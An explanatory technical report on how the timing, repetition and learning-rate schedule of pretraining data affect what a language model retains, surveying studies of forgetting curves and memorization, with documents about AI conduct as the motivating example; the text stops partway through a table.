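# How Data Position Within Pretraining Shapes What a Language Model Retains

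## How a pretraining run is ordered and what it means to retain data

A large language model is a neural network that writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long first stage in which it practises this prediction on trillions of words of web pages, code and scientific papers. The network processes this data in some order, usually only once, and each portion changes it slightly before it processes the next. How much the finished model retains from a portion depends partly on when in pretraining that portion came.

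The order of training data matters to anyone who wants training text to shape a model's conduct. A developer might have a fixed set of documents meant to make a model behave well, such as stories in which an AI system accepts its own shutdown, essays on honesty, and explained refusals of harmful requests. The developer could spread them throughout the pretraining run, save them for the last few percent of it, or train on them separately after it ends.

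Published projects have placed documents about AI behavior at different points in training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, spread synthetic documents about AI conduct through their main runs, at about 1% of 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of general text and 1% of the 50 billion that followed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, put 41 million tokens of documents about a model's intended values into a separate stage between pretraining and any training on example conversations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about their intended character and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. It is unsettled whether the effects of these documents survive later training, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026)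 calls the evidence mixed.

### From text to weights

Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.90 trillion tokens and 3.48 trillion words in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That is about nine words for every ten tokens.

Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so worse predictions have higher loss. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability of one gives 0. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens.

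A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its predictions. Training adjusts them one batch at a time, where a batch is a group of text segments that the model processes together. For each weight, the software computes the gradient, which measures how the loss on that batch would change if the weight changed slightly. An algorithm called the optimizer then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is one update, or step, and the model processes the next batch with the new weights.

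The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The largest is pretrained for 450,000 steps, each on a batch of about 34 million tokens (4,096 segments of 8,192 tokens). The 41 million tokens that Li and colleagues used would fill little more than one of those batches, and five billion tokens would fill about 150. A developer who puts a small dataset into such a run as a single block therefore confines it to a very small fraction of the training steps.

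### The stages of training

The K2-Horizon flagship is a fairly typical recent example. Pretraining covers 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Order matters even within this stage, because the developers updated the data mix shortly before the halfway point. Midtraining then continues next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data, with an emphasis on long documents, reasoning, code, and records of AI agents at work. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has not yet learned to act reliably as an assistant.

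Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For the flagship this meant reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely, and then fine-tuning on roughly 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. The amount of data used at each stage varies a good deal between developers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. Post-training then consists of fine-tuning on examples, preference training (which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning.

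*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining. In this report, it means the last stage of base-model training, on a smaller, selected data mix, usually while the learning rate falls. Continual pretraining is further next-token training of a base model after its original run has ended.

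### Learning rates and weight decay

The gradient gives the direction to move each weight, and the learning rate sets how far the weight moves. Developers vary the learning rate on a schedule during the run. Nearly all schedules start with a warmup, in which the rate rises from about zero to its peak over a few thousand steps. Gradients are large at the start, so full-sized steps would make training unstable.

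After warmup, a constant schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak. A cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, slowly at first, fastest in the middle, then slowly again. A linear-to-zero schedule lowers it in a straight line to zero on the last step. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it in a short final phase. The table gives each schedule's learning rate as a percentage of its peak at several points after warmup. The cosine schedule in the table ends at 10%, and the WSD run decays in a straight line over its last tenth.

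| Schedule | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | 95% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cosine to 10% | 87 | 55 | 23 | 11 | 10 |
| Linear to zero | 75 | 50 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| WSD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

For years, the usual schedule was cosine decay to 10% of the peak learning rate. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey et al., 2025) lists GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 2 among the models that used it. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) explains that the developer must fix the length of a cosine run in advance, because resuming after the decay has ended gives a worse model than a single cosine over the full length. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the decay can begin at any point in the stable phase.

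Large steps early in training move the weights quickly away from their random starting values. But each batch is a small sample of the data, so its gradient contains noise specific to that sample, and large steps keep adding that noise to the weights. Lowering the learning rate towards zero, which is called annealing, makes the later steps smaller and lets the noise from many batches average out.

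Real recipes combine these shapes. OLMo 2 uses a cosine schedule during pretraining, then lowers the learning rate linearly to zero during midtraining. The larger K2-Horizon models keep the rate constant until the end of pretraining, and the developers then average several late copies of the weights, which has an effect similar to decay. Midtraining starts from that average, raises the rate back to its peak, and lowers it to a tenth of the peak over the first 1.1 trillion tokens. Both recipes introduce the selected data while the learning rate is falling, so one cannot tell from the finished model alone how much of any improvement came from the better data and how much from the smaller steps. This makes it harder to learn about data placement from published models.

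Weight decay is a separate setting that makes the optimizer (AdamW in most large runs) shrink all the weights by a small fraction at every step, as it applies the new update. The fraction is the learning rate multiplied by the weight-decay setting. Since a weight is the accumulated result of past updates, shrinking it shrinks the contribution of each one, and the oldest contributions have shrunk the most times. For the K2-Horizon flagship, the fraction is about one part in 100,000. After 98,000 steps, a little over a fifth of pretraining, an old update retains about 37% of its original contribution, and the earliest updates end pretraining with about 1% of theirs. These percentages describe contributions to the weights, and the model learns facts again when later data repeat them. If the learning rate changes during training, the relative weighting of updates depends on the whole schedule.

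### Why order matters in a shuffled run

Within a stage, developers normally shuffle the data, so that every batch is a random draw from the same mix. Shuffling gives every document the same chance of landing in each position, but the positions remain unequal. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) explains that this is because each batch is used at a different point in the weights' development, with a different amount of change still to come.

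At step 1,000 of 450,000, a network has learned little, and a document's update is computed for the weights as they are at that point. Hundreds of thousands of updates follow. Weight decay shrinks the document's contribution, other batches push the same weights in other directions, and a change that once lowered the loss on the document may stop doing so as the rest of the network changes. A document at step 449,000 is followed by only 1,000 more updates, so it avoids nearly all of these effects. But if the learning rate has fallen close to zero by then, the document's own update is tiny. The last text a model reads is therefore not necessarily the text it retains best.

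The effects of position mostly average out for a large category of data. Code, for example, makes up a steady share of a shuffled run, so some of it always falls in the favourable positions. Position matters more for small amounts of data. A phone number that occurs once in the collection has only one position, and a small block of documents on AI conduct goes wherever the developer puts it.

Forgetting is more severe when the kind of data changes. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a network loses competence at one task as it trains on another, for instance when a model trained to follow instructions then trains only on chemistry texts. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. On this view, a network can learn something new without forgetting anything old if it has spare capacity and something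 in the later training preserves its outputs on earlier data. A common way to preserve them is replay, which mixes earlier data into a later stage.

### Four measures of retention

Retention is how much of what a model learned from a piece of data is still present at a later point. Researchers measure it in at least four ways, and much apparent disagreement about data order comes from comparing results that use different measures.

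The strictest sense of retention is verbatim memorization. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a training string as extractable if the model produces it when given the tokens that preceded it in the training data, always choosing the most likely next token. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number is extractable. Researchers commonly supply 50 tokens and check the next 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Short strings can give false positives, because a capable model can complete a stock phrase that was not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a comparison with similar text from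 outside the training data.

A more sensitive measure compares the finished model's loss on an old training batch with its loss on unseen text of the same kind. Bergsma and colleagues do this for every batch in training order and call the resulting plot the training re-evaluation curve. If the loss is 2.40 on a batch from late in the run and 2.45 on fresh text, the difference of 0.05 is evidence that the model retains something from that batch. It means the model gives each token in the batch about 5% more probability, on average, than it otherwise would. Over a 50-token passage, this compounds to a factor of about twelve. The probability of producing the whole passage would still be only around one in 10^52, so a test of verbatim memorization would not detect the effect.

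Most developers care more about performance on held-out tasks, meaning problems that were not in the training data. "High-quality data" usually means data that improve held-out performance on a chosen task when they replace the same amount of ordinary data. For mathematical text, the task might be a set of new problems. For documents about AI conduct, Tice and colleagues use questions like one where the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it follow the developers' stated goals or the model's own.

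Retention can also mean survival, which is whether a behaviour remains after further training on something else. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) measures survival with two losses. For example, if a developer trains a model to follow instructions and a customer then trains it on chemistry, the immediate loss is the model's loss on held-out instruction data before the chemistry training, and the retained loss is its loss on the same data afterwards.

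A model can score high on one of these four measures and low on another. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorize the document describing its intended character without internalizing it. A model can also refuse dangerous requests consistently without being able to recite a line of the text it learned this from.

The comparison with unseen text is also ambiguous. It detects what the model retained that was particular to a batch, but it can miss what the model learned that applies more generally. If a batch of addition problems taught a model to add perfectly, its loss would be very low on both those problems and new ones, so the comparison would show no difference. It would also show no difference if the model had entirely forgotten the batch.

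Survival is the hardest to infer from the rest, because the other three describe the model at a single moment. Two models can give the same answers with quite different weights, and the next stage of training changes the weights. In one model, a behaviour may depend on parts of the network that training on chemistry texts barely changes, while in the other it depends on parts that are also used for chemistry. A better base model does not guarantee survival either. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) discusses catastrophic overtraining, a pattern in which longer pretraining makes later forgetting worse. A developer with a fixed stock of documents may therefore find that the placement with the strongest effect when pretraining ends is a poor one for a model that others will train further.

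## What happens to a text after the model has trained on it

When a model trains on a text, the probability it assigns to that text rises over a few dozen steps, then falls as the model trains on other batches. Training on another copy raises the probability again. How much of the text the model eventually retains depends largely on how soon each copy follows the last.

### Invented facts in a real training run

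Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this cycle step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* To get facts that no model had already been trained on, they had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars under a prime minister named Zorgon. They then took checkpoints (saved copies) of the first OLMo models after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and resumed pretraining on the original data in the original order. The only change was that, every 100 steps, some of the invented passages replaced a little of the ordinary text in the batch. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and forty appeared once. The insertions continued for 1,000 steps, followed by 1,500 steps of ordinary training.

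Each passage had fifteen test sentences with the last phrase missing, and the measure was the log probability the model gave the right phrase. Five sentences came word for word from the passage and tested memorization. Five paraphrased those sentences. The last five tested composition, or combining several statements. One of these was missing the name of the treaty that resulted from Martian diplomacy with the moons of Jupiter.

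Log probability jumped after every insertion, most for the memorization sentences and least for composition. It peaked some steps later, because the optimizer moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, and a batch's gradient stays in that average for dozens of steps. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, saw the same delay in a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens, where the loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model had trained on it. After the peak, the gain began to shrink.

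### The shape of forgetting

To describe the decline, Chang and colleagues divided the gain still present *t* steps after the last peak by the gain at that peak. This retained fraction, R, fell in a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of *t*:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) = a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The reported figures make sense only if the logarithm is base 10, so the decay constant *a* is the share of the peak gain lost each time *t* grows tenfold. With *a* = 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the peak gain between steps 10 and 100, another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, and another between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then slows. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although strictly a power law gives a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

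The table gives the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model as percentages of the peak gain.

| Test | Copies | 170B tokens | 500B tokens | 1.5T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Identical | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Other words | Identical | 24 | 25 | 21 |
| Composition | Identical | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| Memorization | Paraphrased | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| Other words | Paraphrased | 20 | 23 | 21 |
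| Composition | Paraphrased | 14 | 15 | 19 |

Composition builds up least but usually fades most slowly. When the model trained on identical copies of a text, it also forgot more slowly at the last checkpoint. This is more likely due to the learning rate, which had by then fallen to about a third of its value at the first checkpoint, than to a more mature network retaining facts better. When Chang and colleagues retrained all three checkpoints at one constant rate, the last one no longer forgot more slowly.

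These lines are based on 1,500 steps of forgetting. Extended far beyond that data, the line for memorization of identical copies at 500 billion tokens reaches zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) later tested part of that longer range. It repeated the official 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with 7,814 documents inserted, and used the official run, which had otherwise identical data, as the control. The effect of a single exposure was 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

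Those percentages look steeper than Chang's line because the first reading came on average about 500 updates after the exposure, when much of the gain had already gone. Measured from step 500, Chang's line gives roughly 72%, 41% and 15% at the middle of the three intervals, close to the measured values. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the two experiments differ in model size, batch size and learning-rate schedule, but it is decent evidence that the slowing decline continues for thousands of steps after Chang's measurements stop.

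Other recent work has found the same general pattern. In *FOREVER* (2026), a small model fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks forgot earlier tasks about seven times faster at the start of each phase than later in it. Bordt and Pawelczyk tracked the loss on three batches for much longer, and each loss returned to the level of a model that had never trained on that batch.

### Duplicates, paraphrases and batch size

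Ten identical copies produced larger jumps than ten paraphrases on all three kinds of test. The gains from identical copies also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups were about level. Chang and colleagues offer this as one reason removing duplicates from training data helps. Exact repetition looks effective just after training, but much of the advantage is temporary. Exact repetition also favours exact wording over meaning.

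Cutting the batch size from 2,048 text segments to 128 increased the immediate effect of each exposure, as expected when a passage makes up more of its batch, but it also sped up forgetting. For the middle checkpoint, the decay constant for memorization of identical copies rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and the projected point of complete loss fell from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion.

That 37-fold drop overstates the change in the network, because each small-batch step covers a sixteenth as many tokens. Counted in steps, the point of complete loss fell from about 25,000 to 11,000. The small-batch runs also began with a fresh optimizer state, which made their first steps unstable. In practice, though, a fact still has to be repeated after fewer tokens when batches are smaller if the model is to keep it.

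### When repetition outruns forgetting

The fitted line allows a rough calculation of how often a fact must recur. With a decay constant of 0.25 and complete loss at 25,000 steps, 60% of the gain from one exposure remains after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000, and about 17% after 5,000. If the fact recurs at regular intervals and the remaining gains add up, the total rises until each new gain only replaces what the model has forgotten since the previous exposure.

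Suppose the fact's probability starts at 1 in 1,000 and each exposure adds an illustrative 0.3 to its natural logarithm. The table shows the probability the fact settles at just before its next exposure, however long training continues.

| Steps between exposures | Accumulated gain, in single exposures | Probability of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.7 | Near certainty |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1 in 480 |
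| 5,000 | 0.35 | 1 in 900 |
| 25,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

With one exposure every 100 steps, the fact's probability passes 50% after about 100 exposures. With one every 1,000 steps, it stays well below 50%, and would even in a run ten times as long.

The calculation depends on the gains adding up, which has good support. Chang and colleagues found that each exposure after the first added about the same amount. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers between one and 32 times and found that the effect grew in direct proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 per token for one copy to 0.726 for 32 on the natural-log scale.

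Chang and colleagues proposed a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which a model can never learn a fact. They inferred it from the fitted lines and did not test it directly. In the calculation above, the threshold is 25,000 steps, but a model already retains too little of a fact that returns every 1,000 steps for that to be useful in practice. This suggests that the loss of rare facts increases gradually with the interval between exposures, rather than starting at the threshold.

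*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different rule of decay. It simulates 10,000 separate memories. Each exposure closes a fifth of a memory's gap to full strength, and every memory shrinks by 1.5% every 32 updates. At these rates, a memory refreshed every 32 updates would settle at about 93% of full strength, and one refreshed every 3,200 updates would settle at about 5%.

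Real models show the same divide, though not at one fixed number of repetitions. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a study of low-precision training, models rarely learned facts from natural text they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall improved most between about 10 and 100 exposures. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed far more. Every 1,000 steps, they measured how well their model knew four invented texts and adjusted the number of paraphrases in the upcoming data. The model finally answered 25% of the questions about the texts correctly after about 6.5 million tokens of paraphrases per text, or 0.003% of the run. They caution that paraphrases by a small language model may teach less than natural text. For that reason, and because the number of paraphrases kept changing, the 6.5 million figure is a poor estimate of the minimum needed.

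Heavy repetition can leave a lasting effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted benchmark questions with their answers early in training. The effect of questions repeated 144 times had shrunk a great deal after about 150 billion tokens without them, but it was still detectable. In *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, even passages inserted 256 times began to fade once the insertions stopped.

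Related documents reinforce one another, so a document on AI conduct may in effect be repeated more often than its number of copies suggests. About 90% of the tokens that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers. The likelihood of other scientific papers, which neither model had trained on, rose by 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that a paper gained from its own inclusion. A thousand different stories about honest AI systems might likewise act as many exposures to one idea, although this experiment measured the likelihood of text, not conduct.

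### Whether later checkpoints learn less

So far the calculation has treated the network as equally receptive throughout training. Chang and colleagues found little reason to doubt this: an exposure raised log probability about as much at 1.5 trillion tokens as at 170 billion. (Model size did matter, with larger jumps in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one.)

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, came to a different conclusion using checkpoints of the same OLMo models. They looked at the feed-forward layers, where much of a model's factual knowledge seems to reside. Each of these layers produces its output by adding up a large set of stored vectors, with a coefficient for each vector that depends on the input. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of the coefficients over many texts,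 rescaled them to sum to one, and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of vector *i*, and adding the result over all layers gives the model's knowledge entropy. A layer that used 1,000 vectors equally would have an entropy of 6.9 in natural-log units, and one that used only 100 equally would have 4.6. Knowledge entropy fell steadily over pretraining, so later checkpoints relied on fewer vectors. Kim and colleagues suspected that new facts would then repeatedly overwrite the same few vectors.

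To test this, they trained each checkpoint further on biomedical abstracts, with Chang's invented passages mixed in ten times. Later checkpoints learned less from the passages and lost more of their performance on six general benchmarks. Knowledge entropy correlated at 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. These correlations alone are weak evidence that knowledge entropy causes either effect, since anything else that changes steadily during pretraining would also correlate with both.

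Kim and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the final checkpoint. When they scaled up the weights that feed the least-used half of its vectors, the model then learned more and forgot less. Scaling them down had the opposite effect. But the altered model still did worse than a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same treatment tended to harm earlier checkpoints, so narrow use of the vectors is probably only part of the explanation.

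The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Chang and colleagues measured the loss of newly inserted facts while the original run continued at its own learning rate. Kim and colleagues measured the loss of older abilities while the model trained on a new domain, in their main runs at about four times the learning rate of Chang's last 7-billion-parameter checkpoint. The higher rate cannot fully explain Kim's result, since the pattern also appeared at other learning rates and on ordinary web text. Chang's runs at a constant learning rate also show a hint of the pattern, as decay constants rose slightly at later checkpoints for memorization and rewording, though they fell for composition.

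Kim and colleagues did not test whether their result holds inside an uninterrupted pretraining run. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks real facts through pretraining, suggests that it may not, since models acquired the most facts in the last interval of the run, when the learning rate was lowest. Real facts are harder to control than invented ones, however, because a model may have already trained on related statements. For now, knowledge entropy is a reason to expect problems when someone trains a finished base model further, but it is much weaker evidence that pretraining itself becomes less effective towards the end.

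### What is left when recall fails

A model that no longer produces a text may still retain some of what it learned from it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and other models on text containing real email addresses, each appearing exactly once. After each tenth of the training run, they prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of random web text and searched its output for the addresses.

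The model produced some addresses at one checkpoint, failed to produce them at the next, and produced them again later, even though it had not retrained on them. It first produced other addresses well after training on them, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorization. Late in training, assisted memorization accounted for more newly extracted addresses than immediate memorization did.

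Assisted memorization was usually triggered by later text that shared part of the email address, such as a first name. Borkar and colleagues collected 177 cases, removed the overlapping text from the data just before each one, and retrained. Only 10 of the addresses still appeared. For four of the addresses, they also replaced the intervening data with fresh samples. Those addresses became extractable in only about 36% of trials, so time alone was not enough.

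Some of these addresses may be false positives, since a model could assemble one from a common name and a familiar domain. Bordt and Pawelczyk removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized passages from their training data, and the model still completed 74% of them, largely because licences and other boilerplate exist in many near-identical versions. If a model produced an address, stopped producing it and later produced it again, it may have kept a trace of the address in between, but an extraction test alone cannot show this.

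Likelihood can show more directly that a model retains facts it can no longer recall. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model a series of facts, one after another. The model became unable to answer any question about some facts it had learned from repeated statements, yet statements of those facts kept about 69% of the log probability they had gained from training. When the model failed, it often answered with the most recently learned fact, which had interfered with recall of the older one.

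Performance can even recover without retraining on any of the old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), models' recall of old facts collapsed when fine-tuning on new facts began, recovered as it continued, then declined again more slowly. This recovery occurred only when the old and new facts were related in certain ways, and other sets of new facts caused steady forgetting. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), replaying some of the original examples reactivated parts of the network that had supported the earlier knowledge.

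Even a single exposure to a text can have an effect that outlasts post-training. Banaei and colleagues put both their altered model and its control through the full OLMo 2 post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect on likelihood remained. The effect on individual documents was much less stable, with a correlation of only 0.32 between its size before and after post-training. A developer could therefore expect the effect of a collection of documents to persist, without being able to predict which documents would account for it.

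## Whether a finished model remembers late data better than early data

If models gradually forget texts after training on them, a finished model should remember the last texts in its training data best and the first ones worst. The first large test found no effect of order. Later studies of the same models found that order did matter, and in another project, finished models had not memorized texts they had seen only in the first quarter of training. These results are compatible because the studies measured memory in different ways, and some looked at texts scattered through the whole run while others looked at texts confined to one part of it.

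### Pythia's test of training order

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with the exact order of their training data. Half of the models trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and half on a version of it without near-duplicates. Each run covered about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps.

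The team expected the order of the training data to matter. Several members thought of a language model as gradually working new information into what it already represents. If so, the model would have had less time to absorb recent text and should reproduce more of it word for word.

They tested every training sequence for verbatim memorization, using its first 32 tokens as the prompt and checking the next 32. They then divided the sequences into groups of 512 in training order and counted the memorized ones in each group. If memorized sequences turn up independently and at a constant average rate λ, these counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of finding *k* memorized sequences in a group is

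P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

For the two 12-billion-parameter models, the counts matched the best-fitting Poisson distribution very closely. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization, so a developer cannot prevent a model from memorizing a sensitive text by moving it to the start or end of the run. They still recommended placing such texts at the start, because the developer can then notice any memorization before training ends.

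However, this is a weak test for a gradual trend. It compares only how often each count occurs, so shuffling the groups would not change the result. A trend can show up only as extra spread in the counts. Suppose the average is eight memorized sequences per group, and the rate climbs steadily from 10% below that average at the start of training to 10% above it at the end. The standard deviation of the counts would then be 2.87 instead of 2.83, too small a difference to notice on a plot. Comparing the two halves of the run would reveal the trend clearly, with averages of 7.6 and 8.4 over more than 140,000 groups each. If the rate had doubled during training, the standard deviation would have been about 3.2, which the test probably would have detected. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of order on exact recall, but little evidence either way about a small one.

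### Likelihood rises slightly with training order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a more sensitive measure in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, which aimed to help developers prove that someone else's model derives from their own. A palimpsest is a parchment scraped clean and written over, often with the older writing still faintly visible. The researchers reasoned that later training texts similarly cover part of the traces of earlier ones. A model derived from the developer's should then give slightly higher probability to texts from later in the developer's training run, while an unrelated model should not.

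To test a suspect model, they draw a random sample of the developer's training texts, each 64 tokens long, and record when each one appeared in training. They then compute the log probability that the suspect model gives each text. Since some texts are easier to predict than others, they subtract the log probability that an independent reference model gives the same text. Ideally, the reference model was trained on nearly the same data in a different order. Finally, they rank the texts by this difference and by training position, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation), which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

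Because the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model can produce a correlation only by chance. The probability of any given correlation arising this way is known and is called the p-value. The test needs no assumptions about the content of the data, so a very small p-value is strong evidence that the suspect model descends from the developer's run.

The correlations were real but tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With 100,000 texts, the p-value for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was about 10^−142, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08. If one picked two of its training texts at random, the later one would have the higher adjusted log probability about 52.7% of the time. With a million texts, the p-value for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was about 5 × 10^−15, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.008, and the later text would have the higher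 adjusted log probability only 50.3% of the time. The p-value of 10^−142 mostly reflects the number of texts in the sample, not a strong recency effect.

The small effect usually survived further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had made by fine-tuning Pythia and OLMo models, and got p-values of around 10^−8 or lower for all but a handful. The three clearest failures were small Pythia models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, raising their loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. The order of the data in Pythia's first 70,000 steps was also still detectable after another 70,000 steps of pretraining. One widely used Pythia model was probably mislabelled, since it was published as having trained on the deduplicated data but matched the order of the original data in the test.

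To look for the same pattern in a model's output, the researchers sampled text from a Pythia checkpoint and counted how many runs of eight consecutive tokens it shared with each training batch. Later batches had slightly more matches, but the pattern began to show only after roughly a million tokens of output. Training order therefore affects which short phrases a model copies, though far too weakly to notice in ordinary use.

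### How the memory of each batch changes

A rank correlation shows that a model remembers later texts better, but not how this advantage arises. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) tracked how well Pythia remembered individual parts of its data during training. They define memorization as the difference between the log probability a model gives a text and the log probability it would have given had it not trained on that text. Nobody can observe the second log probability directly, because there is only one training run.

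They estimated it with a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences, which uses text the model never trained on to show how much it would have improved anyway:

memorization = (trained text after − trained text before) − (untrained text after − untrained text before)

Suppose the average log probability of some training sequences rises from −5,000 just before the model trains on them to −4,900 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, the average for sequences the model has not trained on rises from −5,010 to −4,930. The first group improved by 100 and the second by 80, so the estimate of memorization is 20. This estimate can be valid even if one group is harder to predict, as long as both would have improved by the same amount had the model trained on neither.

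Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated the data between consecutive checkpoints as one block and sampled about 100 sequences from each. They focused on the first 95,000 steps of the deduplicated runs, after which the models began a second pass through the data. At the first checkpoint after each block, memorization was strongest for early blocks and declined over the run along with the learning rate. By step 95,000, memorization was strongest for the last blocks, and for many early blocks the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. On average, memorization levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on a block, which fits the slowing decline that Chang and colleagues measured with invented facts.

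The model may still have remembered something of the early blocks, even though the result was not statistically significant. Each estimate relied on about 100 sequences, and the analysis had to account for thousands of comparisons between blocks and checkpoints. Kuditipudi's test used tens of thousands of texts to test a single hypothesis, so it could detect traces too faint to establish for any one block.

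Lesci and colleagues suggest that the falling learning rate explains the reversal, since later batches affect the model less but also overwrite less of what it learned just before them. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training dynamics, also points to other influences, citing research in which models took in text most readily 10–20% of the way through training. This may be because, before then, a model does not know enough language to store whole sentences efficiently.

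In the OLMo 2 midtraining experiment by Banaei and colleagues, these two effects came close to balancing. Documents inserted before update 4,000 had a peak effect of 0.084 per token on the natural-log scale, compared with 0.022 for those inserted after update 20,000, when the learning rate was approaching zero. But the early documents then lost most of their effect, while the late ones had little time to lose any. Over the first 90% of the run, moving a document 1,000 updates later raised its final effect by only 0.00036 per token. Across that span, the increase totals about 0.008, compared with an average effect of 0.023 for a single copy.

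This balance depends on the learning-rate schedule, which in OLMo 2's midtraining ended at zero. Pythia used a cosine schedule. If that schedule decayed to the usual 10% of the peak, the learning rate was still about a third of the peak at step 95,000, where Lesci's main analysis ends. Recent blocks had therefore made fairly large changes to the weights, and their effects had not yet faded, which would produce a much stronger recency effect. Banaei and colleagues warn against assuming that early and late documents will be remembered equally well under other schedules.

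### Texts confined to one part of the run

In all the Pythia studies, shuffling determined each text's position. *Hubble* controlled both the position and the number of copies of the texts it studied. It inserted book passages, invented biographies, chat logs, benchmark questions and other texts into web data, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The inserted material made up only 0.08% of the 100 billion training tokens.

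The timing experiment used six models with 1 billion parameters each, and each model received the inserted texts during only one part of its training. One model received them in the first half, one in the second half, and the other four each in a different quarter.

The model that received the texts in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. The model that received them in the last quarter memorized more than a comparison model that received the same number of copies spread over the whole run. Some of that difference comes from spacing, because a text with 256 copies appeared about every 47 steps when confined to a quarter of the run, but about every 190 steps when spread throughout. Comparing the first and last quarters better isolates the effect of position, since the copies were equally close together in both. This comparison shows that position strongly affects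 how well the model remembers texts that stop appearing.

The number of copies also has a large effect. The table covers two models trained on 500 billion tokens, with the inserted texts spread throughout. It shows how often each model had a lower loss on an obscure-book passage it had trained on than on a similar passage it had not trained on. Chance is 50%.

| Copies in training | 1B model | 8B model |
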